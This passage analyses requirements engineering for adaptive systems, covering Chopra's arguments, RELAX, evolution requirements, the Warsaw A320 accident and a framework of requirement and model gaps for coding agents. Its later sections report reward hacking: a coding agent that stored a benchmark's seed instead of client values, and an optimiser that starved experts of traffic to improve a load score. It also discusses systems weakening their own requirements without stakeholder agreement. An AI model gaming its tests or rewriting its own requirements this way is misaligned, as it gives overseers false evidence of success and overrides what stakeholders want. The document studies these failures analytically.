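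The proof is simple if exactly one mode and exactly one set of assumptions within it hold at a time, and the controllers identify both correctly. Suppose the mode is Eᵢ and the assumptions are K. The two-level system selects the machines for Eᵢ and then runs S. In the flattened system, only K ∪ Eᵢ matches, so it also runs S.

Without those conditions, the theorem can fail. Suppose the alarm sounds while the scheduler is e-mailing people, and the mobile network is down. None of the three lines matches this situation. Chopra specifies that a controller that finds no match keeps its current machine running, so the flattened system goes on sending e-mails. The two-level system switches to the controller for its emergency machines, which by Chopra's convention begins with a null machine, so the scheduler does nothing. To restore the equivalence, engineers would have to add a line for this situation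 or give both systems the same default.

Overlapping conditions cause a different problem. If the second line did not include "mail server down", two lines would match on a normal day, and Chopra does not specify which machine should run. He also pairs each machine with exactly one set of conditions, so if the scheduler e-mailed people in both modes, the two uses would have to count as two machines.

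The controllers also have to recognise the conditions correctly. If a faulty sensor reports a fire on an ordinary day, the scheduler will text people and violate p. Chopra treats the controller as a generic component, but notes that Salifu and his co-authors count detecting changes in conditions and running the right machine as further requirements problems. The false alarm supports their view, because engineers need assumptions about the sensor to show that the system will meet its modal requirement.

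Chopra concludes from the theorem that a mode-switching system reasons no more about requirements than a machine-switching system does, since the definition of a machine-switching system does not mention requirements. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from a change of behaviour that a system must be reasoning about its requirements. But the theorem compares only which machines run, so it cannot rule out a program that stores the stakeholders' requirements, consults them before each switch, and behaves in exactly the same way.

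### Whether a system may fall back on another sub-goal

Suppose a goal g has two alternative sub-goals, g′ and g″, and the engineer chooses {g′} as the designated set. If the system violates g′ at runtime, Chopra says it must not try g″ instead, even though either sub-goal would achieve g, because the engineer built the system for {g′}. For example, if the designated requirement is that the scheduler e-mails people, the scheduler must not fall back on calling them.

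Part of this is correct. Achieving g″ does not undo the violation of g′. And if the engineer worked only on g′, nobody has found assumptions and a specification that secure g″. People may not answer their telephones, or the scheduler may be unable to process timetables taken down during a call. Software with an untested option for g″ may also violate another requirement when it uses that option.

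But Chopra's definitions do not support a general ban. In his example, {g″} is also a happy set, so a system that met it would leave the stakeholder with no claim against the engineer. Switching between methods would violate the organiser's requirement only if she wanted one method for all meetings, perhaps so that employees would know which requests are genuine.

The engineer can also designate {g} and treat g′ and g″ as two ways to achieve it. If she finds suitable assumptions and a suitable specification for each, the fallback is machine switching, which Chopra accepts. This is the more natural choice in the example, because the organiser wants the timetables and e-mail is probably just a way to get them.

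Someone may still care about g′ for its own sake. If the company has promised its staff that all requests for their timetables will be in writing, a telephone call breaks the promise even if it produces the timetable. A fallback is therefore legitimate if the stakeholders would accept g″ in place of g′ and engineers have checked that the system can achieve g″ without violating the stakeholders' other requirements. Chopra's answer is right when either condition fails, but too strict when both hold.

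### Finding out what has changed

When a running system starts to behave differently, an investigator can ask five questions.

| Question | If so, what has changed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is the system taking different steps towards the same sub-goal? | The plan | It sends the same e-mails through a backup server. |
| Is it pursuing a different sub-goal? | The sub-goal | It calls people instead of e-mailing them. |
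| Has a statement about the environment turned out to be false? | The domain assumption | The mail server is not working. |
| Has someone rewritten the requirement? | The stated requirement | A manager deletes "no text messages" from the document. |
| Given the same facts, would stakeholders now judge an outcome differently? | The actual requirement | Employees who used to object to texts no longer mind them. |

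The investigator should ask all five questions, because several things can change at once. When the mail server fails and the scheduler calls people, the investigator can find a new sub-goal in the log and a false assumption by testing the server. If nobody has edited the requirements and the stakeholders judge outcomes as before, the requirements have not changed.

A manager can also delete "no text messages" from the document without asking anyone. This changes the stated requirement, but the employees may object to texts as much as before. They may also stop objecting while the old sentence stays in the document for years.

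A system can achieve its goals while a domain assumption is false, so domain assumptions need separate checks. The architecture of Dalpiaz and colleagues has one component that compares domain assumptions with the current state of the environment and others that check for failed goals and tasks. Ali (2011) points out that an assumption may be wrong from the start or become wrong later, and that the requirements model often can't be revised without the designers.

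A single failure may not be enough evidence against an assumption. One unanswered e-mail does not show that people have stopped reading their mail. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde recommend making enough observations before switching, since a decision based on too few can make the system worse. But waiting for more observations also makes the system slower to adapt.

The question about actual requirements is the hardest to answer, because stakeholders may change their judgment after learning something new. Suppose they accept texts once they learn that nobody outside the company can read them. They may have wanted confidentiality all along and stated it imprecisely as a ban on texts. But if they already knew this and now accept texts because they care less about privacy, the actual requirement has changed. The investigator can ask whether they would have accepted such texts a year ago with the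 same information, though they may misremember what they wanted then.

### Diagnosing failures in machine-learning systems

*From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar diagnosis for systems with machine-learning components. Its framework, REAL, also starts from Zave and Jackson's relation, with D for the domain assumptions. In REAL, a system's failure to meet a requirement is evidence that the assumptions are incomplete, that the requirement is imprecise or unrealistic, or that the specification does not secure it, and each explanation has its own repair.

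| Five-question procedure | Repair in REAL |
|---|---|
| Plan or sub-goal | Specification adaptation: change S and keep R |
| Domain assumption | Domain revision: make hidden assumptions explicit in D |
| Stated requirement | Requirement refinement: rewrite R to capture stakeholders' needs more precisely |
| Actual requirement | No separate category |

REAL begins with a failure, so it is less useful when a requirement changes and nothing goes wrong. If employees come to accept texts while the scheduler still uses e-mail, no test will fail, so the framework won't show engineers that they could drop the ban.

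REAL does include a check that the five questions lack. Before engineers repair anything, they ask whether the failure occurred under conditions that the system should handle. Bennaceur and colleagues call the failure valid if it did and spurious otherwise. If a scheduler fails to reach a colleague on an ordinary Wednesday, the failure is valid. The failure is spurious if a tester simulates a colleague with neither a telephone nor an e-mail address and nobody at the company lacks both.

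Bennaceur and colleagues tried the framework on a simulated car that should brake for pedestrians. One component detects pedestrians in camera images, and another applies the brakes. The researchers varied the pedestrians' size, clothing and direction, as well as the weather. The car consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to brake. It also missed them when the simulator's fog was set to 50%. The researchers classed these failures as valid because they considered that much fog a plausible driving condition.

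Most of the repairs changed the specification and kept the requirement fixed. A larger detection model was more accurate but took 7.22 milliseconds per image instead of 5.62, and the car still braked too late at short distances. Further training on 1,000 examples of child pedestrians reduced collisions from 100% to 0% in the normal-weather scenarios that had failed before, and raised successful braking from 0% to 100% in the fog. Training on 50 examples of failures had little effect.

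The researchers also tried making the car brake gently when the detector was at least 30% confident and fully when it was more than 85% confident. Collisions with children fell from 100% of runs to 8% (2 of 25). This is again a new way to meet the old requirement, even though the car now slows down for objects it used to ignore. The new braking rule might violate a different requirement, such as a smooth ride.

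The final repair, which Bennaceur and colleagues place at the level of requirements, combines several kinds of change. They set limits on visibility, which are assumptions about when the car will drive, and thresholds for response time and detector confidence, which concern the machine. They also replace the general demand for braking with guarantees that depend on how uncertain the detector is.

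The limits on visibility show why engineers need to be careful when they revise domain assumptions. If they decide that the car is not meant for heavy fog, collisions in heavy fog become spurious failures, and the relation between D, S and R may hold again without any change to the car. But pedestrians are no safer unless the engineers make the new assumption true, for instance with a sensor that prevents the car from starting a journey in heavy fog.

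The graded guarantees may have changed the requirement itself. They might express more exactly what stakeholders meant by safe braking, or they might allow collisions that the stakeholders would never have accepted. Bennaceur and colleagues report that no actual stakeholders took part in the evaluation, so their experiment cannot show which is the case.

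## Whether a system can relax or revise its own requirements

In the experiment with the simulated car, the engineers rewrote the braking requirement between test runs. A system that must run continuously cannot always wait for engineers to do this. From 2005 onwards, several research groups proposed that a running system could do some of this work itself, by replacing its requirements or relaxing them in bad conditions. Chopra devotes much of the 2012 paper to attacking these proposals.

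### The case for flexible requirements

*RELAX* (Whittle, Bencomo and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Under environmental uncertainty, the requirements stay the same, but nobody knows whether the system will meet conditions such as failed sensors, noisy networks or unexpected behaviour by people. Under behavioural uncertainty, the requirements need to change. For example, a space probe may get an opportunity in mid-flight to do science that its designers did not foresee.

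Whittle and colleagues use the example of a smart office to show the trouble that environmental uncertainty causes. The office has to keep the business contacts on Alice's phones and desktop computer identical at all times. A designer could achieve this by copying each change to all the devices, or to none if any device fails to respond. A single broken phone would then keep new contacts off every other device. The designer could write an exception for broken phones, then another for network faults, and so on. Whittle and colleagues object that this leads to a tree of alternative requirements covering only the conditions somebody thought of.

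Sawyer, Bencomo and colleagues point out in *Requirements-Aware Systems* that developers can revise requirements in time only if conditions change slowly. Otherwise, they have to decide at design time, with poorer information than the running system will later get from its own sensors. Suppose a web service becomes too slow and the system could switch to a faster equivalent. The switch might violate a cost or security requirement. Developers can weigh this because they can consult the requirements, and Sawyer and colleagues want the running system to be able to consult them too.

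### Degrees of satisfaction

In the RELAX method, engineers ask stakeholders which requirements must always hold and leave those unchanged. If conditions could make one of the others impossible to meet, the engineers may rewrite it with a phrase such as "as many as possible" or "as early as possible". They also record which features of the environment matter and which sensor readings provide information about them. One such record, "Motion sensors provide the location of Alice", is a domain assumption in the terms of K, S ⊢ R.

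The main case study concerns Mary, a 65-year-old widow with high blood pressure in a smart home. The home must raise an alarm if it detects no activity by Mary for a certain number of waking hours. Her fridge must also read the electronic tags on all food packages to monitor her diet. In the relaxed version of the fridge requirement, it reads as many packages as possible. If the home has too little power for both jobs, the fridge may read fewer packages so that the alarm keeps working.

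Whittle and colleagues define the relaxed phrases in fuzzy logic, in which a thing can belong to a set to a degree between 0 and 1. For "as early as possible", the degree is 1 if the event happens at once, and it falls the later the event happens, without ever reaching 0. The degree for a two-hour delay measures how well two hours counts as early, rather than the probability that the event happens within two hours.

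Baresi and Pasquale, in *Adaptation Goals for Adaptive Service-oriented Architectures*, apply fuzzy goals to an imaginary news website that should respond as early as possible. A response time of up to 3 seconds satisfies the goal to degree 1, and one of more than 7 seconds to degree 0. In between, the degree falls in a straight line:

d(t) = (7 − t) / 4, for 3 ≤ t ≤ 7

A response after 4 seconds therefore has degree 0.75, and one after 6 seconds 0.25. When the average response time exceeds 3 seconds, the site switches its goal from providing news with pictures to providing only text. If this does not help enough, it adds servers. Fast responses take precedence over pictures because the designers gave them a higher priority.

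### Whether a relaxed requirement can fail

Chopra, in *Requirements-Driven Adaptation*, objects that nobody could show that a fridge violates a requirement to read "as many as possible" of its packages, even if its designers built it never to check its contents. This sounds too strong. If the fridge holds ten packages, has plenty of power and nothing else to do, and reads none of the packages, it has not read as many as possible.

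The formal definition in RELAX shows why he has a point. If n is the number of packages read, the relaxed requirement is

AF (n ∈ S)

where S is a fuzzy set to which 0 belongs with degree 0 and larger numbers belong with higher degrees. A fridge that never reads anything thus gets the lowest possible mark. But AF means "on every course of events, at some time", so an observer who has seen no readings for a week cannot rule out readings next week. The definition has the same gap as "eventually". A deadline would close it, for instance an hour after somebody puts a package in, although the observer would still need to know how many packages the fridge could have read in that hour.

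Chopra's complaint that vague terms leave the stakeholder's decisions to engineers applies here too, since designers could take "as soon as possible" to mean two minutes, twenty minutes or four hours. In RELAX, stakeholders decide which requirements may give way, but their agreement that a requirement may give way does not settle how far. (In the case study, Whittle and colleagues simulated even the first decision, using an existing description of the smart home.)

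The news site's goal is less open to these objections, because anyone can observe a response time of more than 7 seconds. If the stakeholders also refuse to accept any degree below 0.7, the limit becomes 7 − 4 × 0.7 = 4.2 seconds. In *Requirements problem and solution concepts for adaptive systems*, Jureta wants a minimum of this kind for every relaxed requirement. A relaxed requirement then has a falsifiable minimum and a preference for doing better. The minimum can go into Chopra's designated set, and the fuzzy degrees rank the systems that meet it.

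Chopra would instead tie the fridge requirement to a situation, so that it applies in normal operation and lapses in abnormal conditions. Whittle and colleagues could reply that somebody would again have to list those conditions, but the engineer can avoid this by describing the conflict instead of its causes. The requirement could be that the fridge reads every package within an hour unless this would delay Mary's alarm. This exception covers power cuts and causes that nobody has thought of, and an investigator could use records of the home's power use to show that the fridge had violated the requirement.

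A rule about conflicts does not help if no part of the system can cope with the situation. Chopra cites the nuclear accident at Fukushima, where the plant shut down its reactor and tried other means of cooling it, but the core still melted down. The plant's designers had not allowed for such a strong earthquake and tsunami at the same time.

### Reasoning about requirements at runtime

Some programs can inspect and change their own architecture while they run, which is called reflection. Sawyer and colleagues propose extending this to requirements. The system would keep a goal model in memory, with operations such as *delete_requirement* and *replace_requirement*, and a link between the model and the software would keep the two consistent. Maintenance staff could also query the model, for example to see which assumptions a goal depends on. The paper is a research agenda, and its open problems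 include how a system should weigh conflicting objectives and how it could explain its decisions to users.

*The Four Levels of Requirements Engineering for and in Dynamic Adaptive Systems* (Berry, Cheng and Zhang, 2005) had already described adaptive systems as doing requirements engineering themselves. It divides requirements engineering into four levels.

| Level | Who does it | What they do |
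|---|---|---|
| 1 | People | Decide which programs the system can switch between, and what each one does |
| 2 | The running system | Detects that its current program no longer fits and selects another |
| 3 | People | Decide how the system will detect this and make the selection |
| 4 | People | Research adaptation in general |

Berry and colleagues give the example of an e-mail system for people with brain injuries. It monitors what a user types, assigns her to a category of user, and changes its features to suit. They call this requirements engineering because the system determines what input to expect and how to respond.

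Chopra replies that any program with an if-else statement would then qualify. In his view, the creative part of requirements engineering is working out what the responses should be, and people did that beforehand. Berry and colleagues largely agree about the facts. They state that people at level 3 plan all the code for level 2, and they count it as a degenerate case of adaptation when a program merely checks its input and shuts down. The limit of what the programmers planned for is the system's "envelope of adaptability".

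They based this limit on the premise that software would not be able to think or be creative in the foreseeable future. That premise is less plausible now, because the coding agents that Ma and colleagues tested write programs nobody prepared in advance, so a system built on such an agent does not have to choose from a fixed list. This widens the envelope, but a new program can still serve a requirement that no stakeholder has.

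Chopra also argues generally against reasoning about requirements at runtime. The requirements R are a problem, and a suitable pair (K, S) is its solution. Before the system runs, an engineer reasons about the problem to find the solution. The running system implements S, so it is the solution, and Chopra finds it absurd that a solution could reason about the problem it solves.

Calling R the problem and (K, S) the solution is a harmless definition. The engineer did her reasoning before the system ran, but a person or a program could repeat that reasoning later.

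The argument wrongly treats the running system as the solution, S. S is a description, and the scheduler is a machine that fits it. A machine can have properties that its description lacks, so the fact that S cannot reason does not show that the scheduler cannot.

Some solutions can reason about the problems they solve. A company that struggles to arrange meetings may hire a secretary, who can think about why meetings were so hard to arrange. Chopra might answer that he means only that machines cannot, but the argument then depends on what machines can do. He accepts that a program given formal descriptions of K and S can check whether a model satisfies a formal requirement. Engineers could install such a program in the scheduler together with its two requirements, that the organiser has everyone's timetable by Thursday noon and that employees receive no texts. When the mail server fails,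 the scheduler could then reason about its own requirements, working out that telephoning satisfies both and that texting violates the second.

A year earlier, Chopra had imagined a "requirements engine" that would read a requirements specification as a program, work out a strategy, monitor its success and try another if necessary. This fits his later position only if the engine reads a representation of the requirements.

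A system can hold, inspect and revise a record of its requirements, but his objection does hold against the stronger claim that editing this record changes the requirements themselves. Suppose the scheduler uses *delete_requirement* to remove the ban on texts from its memory and then texts everyone. Like the manager who deletes the ban from a document, it has changed only the stated requirement. Reflection links the stored requirements to the software, so changing one changes the other, but it does not link them to what the employees want.

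### Rules for weakening a requirement

Stakeholders can also decide in advance when a system should relax a requirement. Souza, Lapouchnian and colleagues (2010), in *Awareness Requirements for Adaptive Systems*, introduce awareness requirements, which concern the success or failure of other requirements or of domain assumptions. One of their examples, for an ambulance dispatch system, is that ambulances arrive within 10 minutes in 60% of cases and within 15 minutes in 80%, measured daily. If they do not, the system sends a message to all its users. A second awareness requirement is that the first never fails. If it does, the system lowers both targets by ten percentage points.

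With invented figures of 50 calls a day, the two rules work like this.

| | Target: within 10 / 15 minutes | Actual arrivals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 30 / 40 | 28 / 38 | Fails. The system sends the message and lowers the targets. |
| Tuesday | 25 / 35 | 28 / 38 | Passes. No message. |

Patients waited as long on Tuesday as on Monday. Souza and colleagues explain that the lower targets are meant to avoid sending the same message again unless performance gets worse. The new figures are thus the threshold for an alert, and nobody has agreed that slower ambulances are good enough. A manager who reads only that Tuesday's requirement was met could easily miss this.

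To test the monitoring, Souza and colleagues wrote scenarios in which each type of awareness requirement succeeded, failed or remained undecided. The monitor classified all of them correctly. The test shows that software can detect such failures, but not that lowering the targets is a good response.

Souza, Lapouchnian and Mylopoulos, in *(Requirement) Evolution Requirements for Adaptive Systems*, add evolution requirements, which are rules that change other requirements. They count these rules as requirements because the rules come from stakeholders and describe desirable properties of the system. One such rule replaces a requirement R with a weaker one, R⁻, once the system has violated R too often within a week. A rule can also make a requirement stricter or end it on a certain date.

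*Requirements-Driven Software Evolution*, an extended version of the paper by Souza, Lapouchnian and colleagues, includes a rule for a meeting scheduler. The weekly success rate for collecting timetables should not fall twice in a row. If it does, the scheduler may relax the limit to three falls in a row, but only once every three months. Suppose the rate falls from 90% to 86% and then to 83% over three weeks. The scheduler relaxes the limit and changes nothing else. If the rate then rises to 85%, the scheduler closes the case. If the rate drops to 81%, it breaks the relaxed limit too, and the scheduler warns the support staff because it cannot relax the limit again so soon.

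To evaluate their framework, Souza and colleagues designed an ambulance dispatch system based on the inquiry into the failure of the London Ambulance Service's computer system. One awareness requirement was that registering an emergency call should never fail. If it did fail, the system was to try again after five seconds, and if it failed again, the system was to stop detecting the caller's location automatically so that staff would enter it by hand. In the simulation, registration failed twice, the framework triggered the two responses in the right order, and registration then succeeded. In a separate test with goal models of 100 to 1,000 elements, the framework's running time grew in proportion to model size.

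The simulated dispatch system only acknowledged the instructions it received, and no dispatchers or callers took part. The published run therefore shows that the rules can operate as written, but not that stakeholders would like the results. It also does not show a requirement being weakened. The second response belongs to a strategy called "relax", but it dropped only one sub-goal, and the system still had to register the call.

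Another rule for the same system would change the targets themselves. If the rate of punctual arrivals keeps falling, the system measures the trend over 60 days instead of 30 and, to compensate, raises the required rate from 75% to 80%. The published run does not include this rule. Souza and colleagues also acknowledge that large sets of rules are hard to maintain, rules can conflict, and their framework cannot handle several failures at once.

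Jureta argues that adaptive systems of this kind do not fit K, S ⊢ R. The relation requires a consistent specification, but an adaptive system may need two that contradict each other, such as "contact people only by e-mail" and "contact people only by telephone". He would replace the single specification with a "requirements roadmap", a set of specifications and evolution requirements for moving between them. The contradiction disappears, however, if the specification is "only by e-mail while the mail server works, and otherwise only by telephone". Jureta's stronger argument is that the relation can show that a specification is good enough, but an adaptive system may also have to search for a better one. That is a reason to add preferences, which the system can pursue while the requirements stay the same.

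### Who authorised the change

An evolution requirement can be written out as a single requirement:

C: R applies until it has failed more than N times in a week, and from then on R⁻ applies.

When the rule takes effect, R⁻ replaces R, but C stays the same. A stakeholder who agreed to C has already accepted R⁻ for this situation. C resembles a requirement with an exception for emergencies, but an emergency such as a fire starts outside the system, while the system's own failures trigger the change to the weaker target. The system therefore has to do less when it performs badly. That may be acceptable for an alert threshold, but the public might not accept it for the speed of ambulances. Limiting the change to once every three months, for example, reduces the problem. The failures that led to the change remain violations of R.

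A weakening that the system devises itself does not change what its stakeholders require. Suppose the scheduler cannot collect all the timetables by noon on Thursday and changes the deadline in its memory to Friday. Nobody agreed to Friday, so the organiser still has the same complaint on Thursday afternoon. If she later accepts Friday, she is the one who changes the requirement. The scheduler could instead propose the new deadline and wait for her answer. Similarly, when the dispatch system of Souza and colleagues receives more calls than the staff can handle, it must leave the decision to hire more people to management.

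Stakeholders can delegate part of the decision. The organiser might allow the scheduler to postpone the deadline by up to a day if at least two people have not replied. The scheduler then chooses the time, but she has set the limit, and a deadline on Saturday would violate it. If she lets it choose any date, no date can violate the requirement, which again amounts to "eventually".

The proposals differ in how much they leave to people.

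| Proposal | What the running system changes | Who decides beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| RELAX | How far it satisfies a relaxed requirement | Stakeholders decide which requirements may give way, and designers often decide how far |
| Fuzzy and adaptation goals | Which goals it pursues, such as text instead of pictures | Whoever writes the rules and the satisfaction functions |
| Awareness and evolution requirements | Targets, thresholds and sub-goals | Stakeholders, if the rules really come from them |
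| Berry and colleagues' level 2 | Which program it runs | People working at levels 1 and 3 |
| Requirements reflection | The stored goal model | Whoever marks which requirements the system may trade off |

Reflection gives the system the most freedom, because *replace_requirement* can in principle insert any text. An agent built on a language model could write a weaker version of almost any requirement and a plausible reason for it. The new version would become a requirement only if the stakeholders accepted it, or if they had already agreed to a rule that covers it.

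## Failures that follow when the goal is taken for the requirement

A scheduler that moves its own deadline from Thursday to Friday can log a success on Friday morning, even though the organiser can still complain that it missed Thursday's deadline. A system can reach its encoded goal without meeting the requirement, or meet the requirement without reaching the goal. The scheduler's original goal was to find an hour that was free in all six calendars and send five invitations. There are four possible results, depending on whether it reaches that goal and whether it meets the organiser's requirement.

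| | Everyone required can attend | Someone required cannot attend |
|---|---|---|
| The scheduler reaches its goal | The calendars are accurate, and all six people come. | A colleague forgot to enter a dentist's appointment. |
| The scheduler misses its goal | One invitation never goes out, but the colleague hears about the meeting at lunch. | The mail server fails, and nobody learns of the meeting. |

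A log of goals records whether the scheduler reached its goal for each meeting, but not whether everyone could attend. Suppose that, out of 200 meetings (invented figures), the scheduler reached its goal and everyone could attend in 150, it reached its goal but someone could not attend in 20, it missed its goal but everyone could attend in 20, and it missed its goal and someone could not attend in 10. The scheduler then reached its goal 170 times, and everyone could attend 170 times. Because both rates are 85%, a manager who compared them might conclude that the log is reliable, although it is wrong about 40 meetings, or one in five. To discover this, she would have to compare the log with attendance meeting by meeting.

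### What the mistaken belief adds

Some of these failures come from the goal itself, since a forgotten appointment causes a clash whatever anyone believes about the goal. But an organiser who knows the goal is only a stand-in for the requirement can ask people to confirm important meetings and look for the cause when somebody is missing. If she believes the goal is the requirement, she has no reason to do either.

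The belief also affects what people monitor. A support team that treats the log as a record of satisfied requirements will investigate the 30 meetings in the lower row, 20 of which went well, and overlook the 20 clashes in the upper row.

People can make the same mistake with proofs. An engineer might prove that the scheduler never books an hour when one of the six calendars has an entry. This is useful because it rules out a whole class of programming errors. But concluding that all six people can attend requires assuming that their calendars are complete, which the proof does not show.

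Finally, people who believe that the goal is the requirement stop consulting stakeholders. Suppose the team starts working from home two days a week, and the organiser now needs everyone in the same room. The scheduler still meets its old goal, so its engineers see no reason to ask her whether anything has changed.

An investigator can separate the two sources of failure by asking whether the failure would have happened if everyone had known that the goal was a stand-in for the requirement. The first clash over a forgotten appointment probably would have happened anyway, but the fiftieth probably wouldn't, because somebody would have noticed the pattern. A better goal, such as one that includes confirmations, reduces the number of clashes, but the engineers can tell whether it does only by checking something other than the goal.

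### The requirement gap, the model gap and the evaluation gap

Krentsel and colleagues apply their framework for coding agents to such failures. Its symbols correspond to those of K, S ⊢ R as follows.

| Krentsel and colleagues | Nearest equivalent in K, S ⊢ R | On the scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| I, stakeholder intent | The actual requirements behind R | The people the organiser needs can come |
| R, recorded requirements | R, the stated requirements | "Find an hour when all six are free" |
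| W, the real world | The environment itself | Six people, their commitments and their mail |
| M, the environment model | K, the domain assumptions | Calendars are up to date |
| P, the program | A machine built to satisfy S | The scheduling program |
| E, the evaluator | No symbol | Tests with sample calendars |

The newer framework has no separate symbol for S, because E checks the program directly against R. M is also broader than K, because it includes assumptions about the evaluator, for example that a dummy mail server in the tests behaves like the real one.

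The requirement gap is the difference between I and R. It can arise from an omission, an ambiguity, a conflict between requirements, or a change in what people want. For example, "Prioritize VIP traffic" may mean different things to a company's networking and billing teams. The model gap is the difference between M and W. The evaluation gap arises when E accepts a program that violates R under conditions that M covers, usually because the tests do not exercise all of those conditions. A sound proof can close the evaluation gap, but not the requirement gap or the model gap.

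Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify those two gaps as closed. To certify that the requirement gap is closed, someone would have to show that R permits exactly the behaviour that stakeholders would accept. Nobody can feasibly ask stakeholders about every possible case, and people often cannot state the rule behind their judgments or foresee the cases that matter. For example, until an agent pays out its first four-figure refund, a company may not realise that it wants a person to approve large ones. A program could be trained to predict the stakeholders' judgments, but two such programs can match every past judgment and still give different predictions for a new case.

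The model gap is a different problem because reasoning within the model M cannot show whether M omits something important about the world W. The same is true of a more detailed model. Engineers can test the program in the real world, but some conditions, such as a large outage, are too expensive or dangerous to test, and others have not arisen yet. Releasing the program may also change how people behave. For example, colleagues may start blocking out their afternoons so that the scheduler can't use them.

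These arguments are about whether anyone can be certain that the gaps are closed, and they do not show that the gaps are large in any particular system. Krentsel and colleagues make an exception for tightly bounded cases such as the 8-bit adder. An engineer who has spent a year asking attendees about their meetings has good evidence that the scheduler serves them, even without a certificate. More evidence would not help where stakeholders have no view until they see the result, because there is nothing yet for R to match.

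### A store that did not store and a balancer that did not serve

A key-value store is a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. Krentsel and colleagues report that an agent asked to speed one up delivered about six times the throughput and passed every correctness test. The benchmark generated its values predictably from a starting number, or seed, so the agent's program stored the seed instead of the values and recalculated each value when the benchmark asked for it.

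Krentsel and colleagues find both gaps here. Nobody had written down that the store must keep whatever values its clients supply, and Krentsel and colleagues admit they had not thought to state it. The benchmark's values were also predictable, unlike those of real clients.

The model gap matters more for catching this program. If the developers had added the missing requirement but kept the old benchmark, the program would still have returned the right value every time, and only someone who read the code would have objected. If the benchmark had used unpredictable values, the program would have failed even without the new requirement, provided that the tests checked what it returned. In the older notation, let R be "every request returns the value last saved", and let K include "all values come from the benchmark's generator". Then K, S ⊢ R holds for the agent's program, but K is false as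 soon as a real client uses it. Writing the requirement down is still worthwhile, because it gives testers a reason to look for other shortcuts.

The load balancer in their other example has only a requirement gap. Some AI models consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and each piece of input goes to only a few of them. An optimiser had to spread the work evenly, and it improved its score by sending no traffic at all to some experts. An invented score shows how this can happen. Divide the load of the busiest expert by the average load of the experts that receive traffic, so that 1 is the best possible result. Four experts with 40, 30, 20 and 10 requests score

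40 / 25 = 1.6

whereas loads of 50, 50, 0 and 0 score 50 / 50 = 1. More realistic traffic would not expose the fault, because the score would reward the same trick on real requests. Somebody has to add that the system must serve every expert.

Krentsel and colleagues count both cases as reward hacking, which they define as a search process selecting a program because it benefits from one of the two gaps. This definition does not require an intention to deceive. An agent is reward hacking if it removes the locks that prevent timing errors to gain speed, and passes because the test workload never triggers those errors. Merely overlooking a timing error that the tests also miss does not count.

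Agents can also add requirements of their own instead of exploiting gaps in the requirements. For example, an agent might decide that the store should delete entries after thirty days, although no stakeholder wants this. Krentsel and colleagues classify such additions as hallucination.

### The Warsaw landing

A false domain assumption can do harm even when no search process exploits it. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm. According to Höhl and Ladkin (1997), none of its braking systems worked for about nine seconds after landing, and the wheel brakes took about thirteen seconds to start working. The plane ran off the end of the runway, hit an earth bank and caught fire. Two of the 70 people on board died.

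Besides its wheel brakes, the plane could slow down with spoilers, which are panels on the wings, and with reverse thrust from the engines. Once a pilot had selected them, they operated only under conditions that served as a test for being on the ground:

spoilers extend ⇔ both main struts compressed ∨ wheels on both sides above 72 knots

reversers deploy ⇔ both main struts compressed

The struts are the shock absorbers in the landing gear. The wheel brakes had a separate condition, which depended on wheel speed on both sides.

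The right main gear touched the runway 770 metres from its start. The left gear followed nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. For those 755 metres the plane was on the runway, but the condition for reverse thrust was false because only one strut had weight on it. The spoilers and reversers began to work when the left gear touched down, and the wheel brakes about four seconds after that. The plane was still moving at 72 knots when it left the runway.

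In K, S ⊢ R, the requirement R was that the pilots be able to brake when the plane was on the runway. The specification S was the set of conditions above. The domain assumption K, connecting S to R, was that a plane on the runway has weight on both main struts or, for the spoilers, wheels turning fast on both sides. For nine seconds that assumption was false, so the pilots could not brake although the system followed its specification. Even a correct proof that the software implemented these conditions would not have helped them.

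Van Lamsweerde's short account of the accident covers only the wheels, which do not turn when a plane aquaplanes. Wheel speed affected the spoilers and the brakes, but reverse thrust depended only on the struts.

The false assumption was only one of several causes. The plane came in with a tailwind, about 20 knots faster than recommended for its weight, and there was water on the runway. Three of the four main tyres were considerably worn. Höhl and Ladkin argue that the official report's conclusions leave out some fundamental causes that the body of the report mentions. On a dry runway, or at a lower speed, the plane might have stopped in time despite the delay.

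### Revising requirements after release

Since nobody can certify that R and M are right, Krentsel and colleagues propose a second loop around the one in which the agent revises its program. This outer loop starts when new evidence reduces confidence in the program, before or after release. The team preserves what it needs to reproduce the problem, decides what was at fault, revises it and runs the agent's loop again. The team then releases the new version gradually, with limits on how many users it can affect and a tested way to undo the change.

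| What the team finds | What it revises |
|---|---|
| P violates R under conditions that M covers | P, with a new check in E |
| R permits behaviour that stakeholders reject | R, and then E to check the new requirement |
| W differs from M in a way that matters | M, E or the safeguards, and P if necessary |

For the key-value store, this means adding the storage requirement and making the benchmark's values unpredictable. The developers might also install a monitor that checks that the store returns the values clients saved, and release the program to a small group first.

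Krentsel and colleagues want monitors for the assumptions in M as well as the requirements in R, because an assumption can fail before anyone sees a violated requirement. For example, the scheduler could record how often people decline an hour that their calendars show as free. A rising rate would suggest that the calendars were becoming less reliable, even in a month when every important meeting happened to go well.

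Adding automated reviewers does not replace this loop. They may catch ordinary errors, but if they work from the same R and M as the agent that wrote the program, they can overlook the same omissions. The additional evidence has to come from deployment and from people with the authority to decide what is acceptable. A rejected result does not always mean that the original approval was a mistake, because a program can pass its tests and run properly until a driver update reduces its available memory.

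Krentsel and colleagues have not tested the loop as a whole, though many of its parts, such as gradual release, are established practice. The loop also relies on somebody noticing and reporting the failure. Clients of a database will soon complain about wrong values, but a colleague who cannot attend a meeting may just stay away. Where the first failure can kill people, as at Warsaw, engineers have to look for false assumptions before release, because evidence from deployment comes too late.

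### When a reward function is hackable

Reward hacking also has a mathematical theory. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a true reward function, which ranks policies as the designer would, with a proxy that the system optimises. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π under two reward functions. The pair is hackable if there are two available policies π and π′ such that

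J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A pair of reward functions is hackable if some change of policy scores better under one and worse under the other. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a separate reward for each room. The rewards below are listed in that order.

| True reward | Proxy | Hackable? | Policies that show it |
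|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | None |
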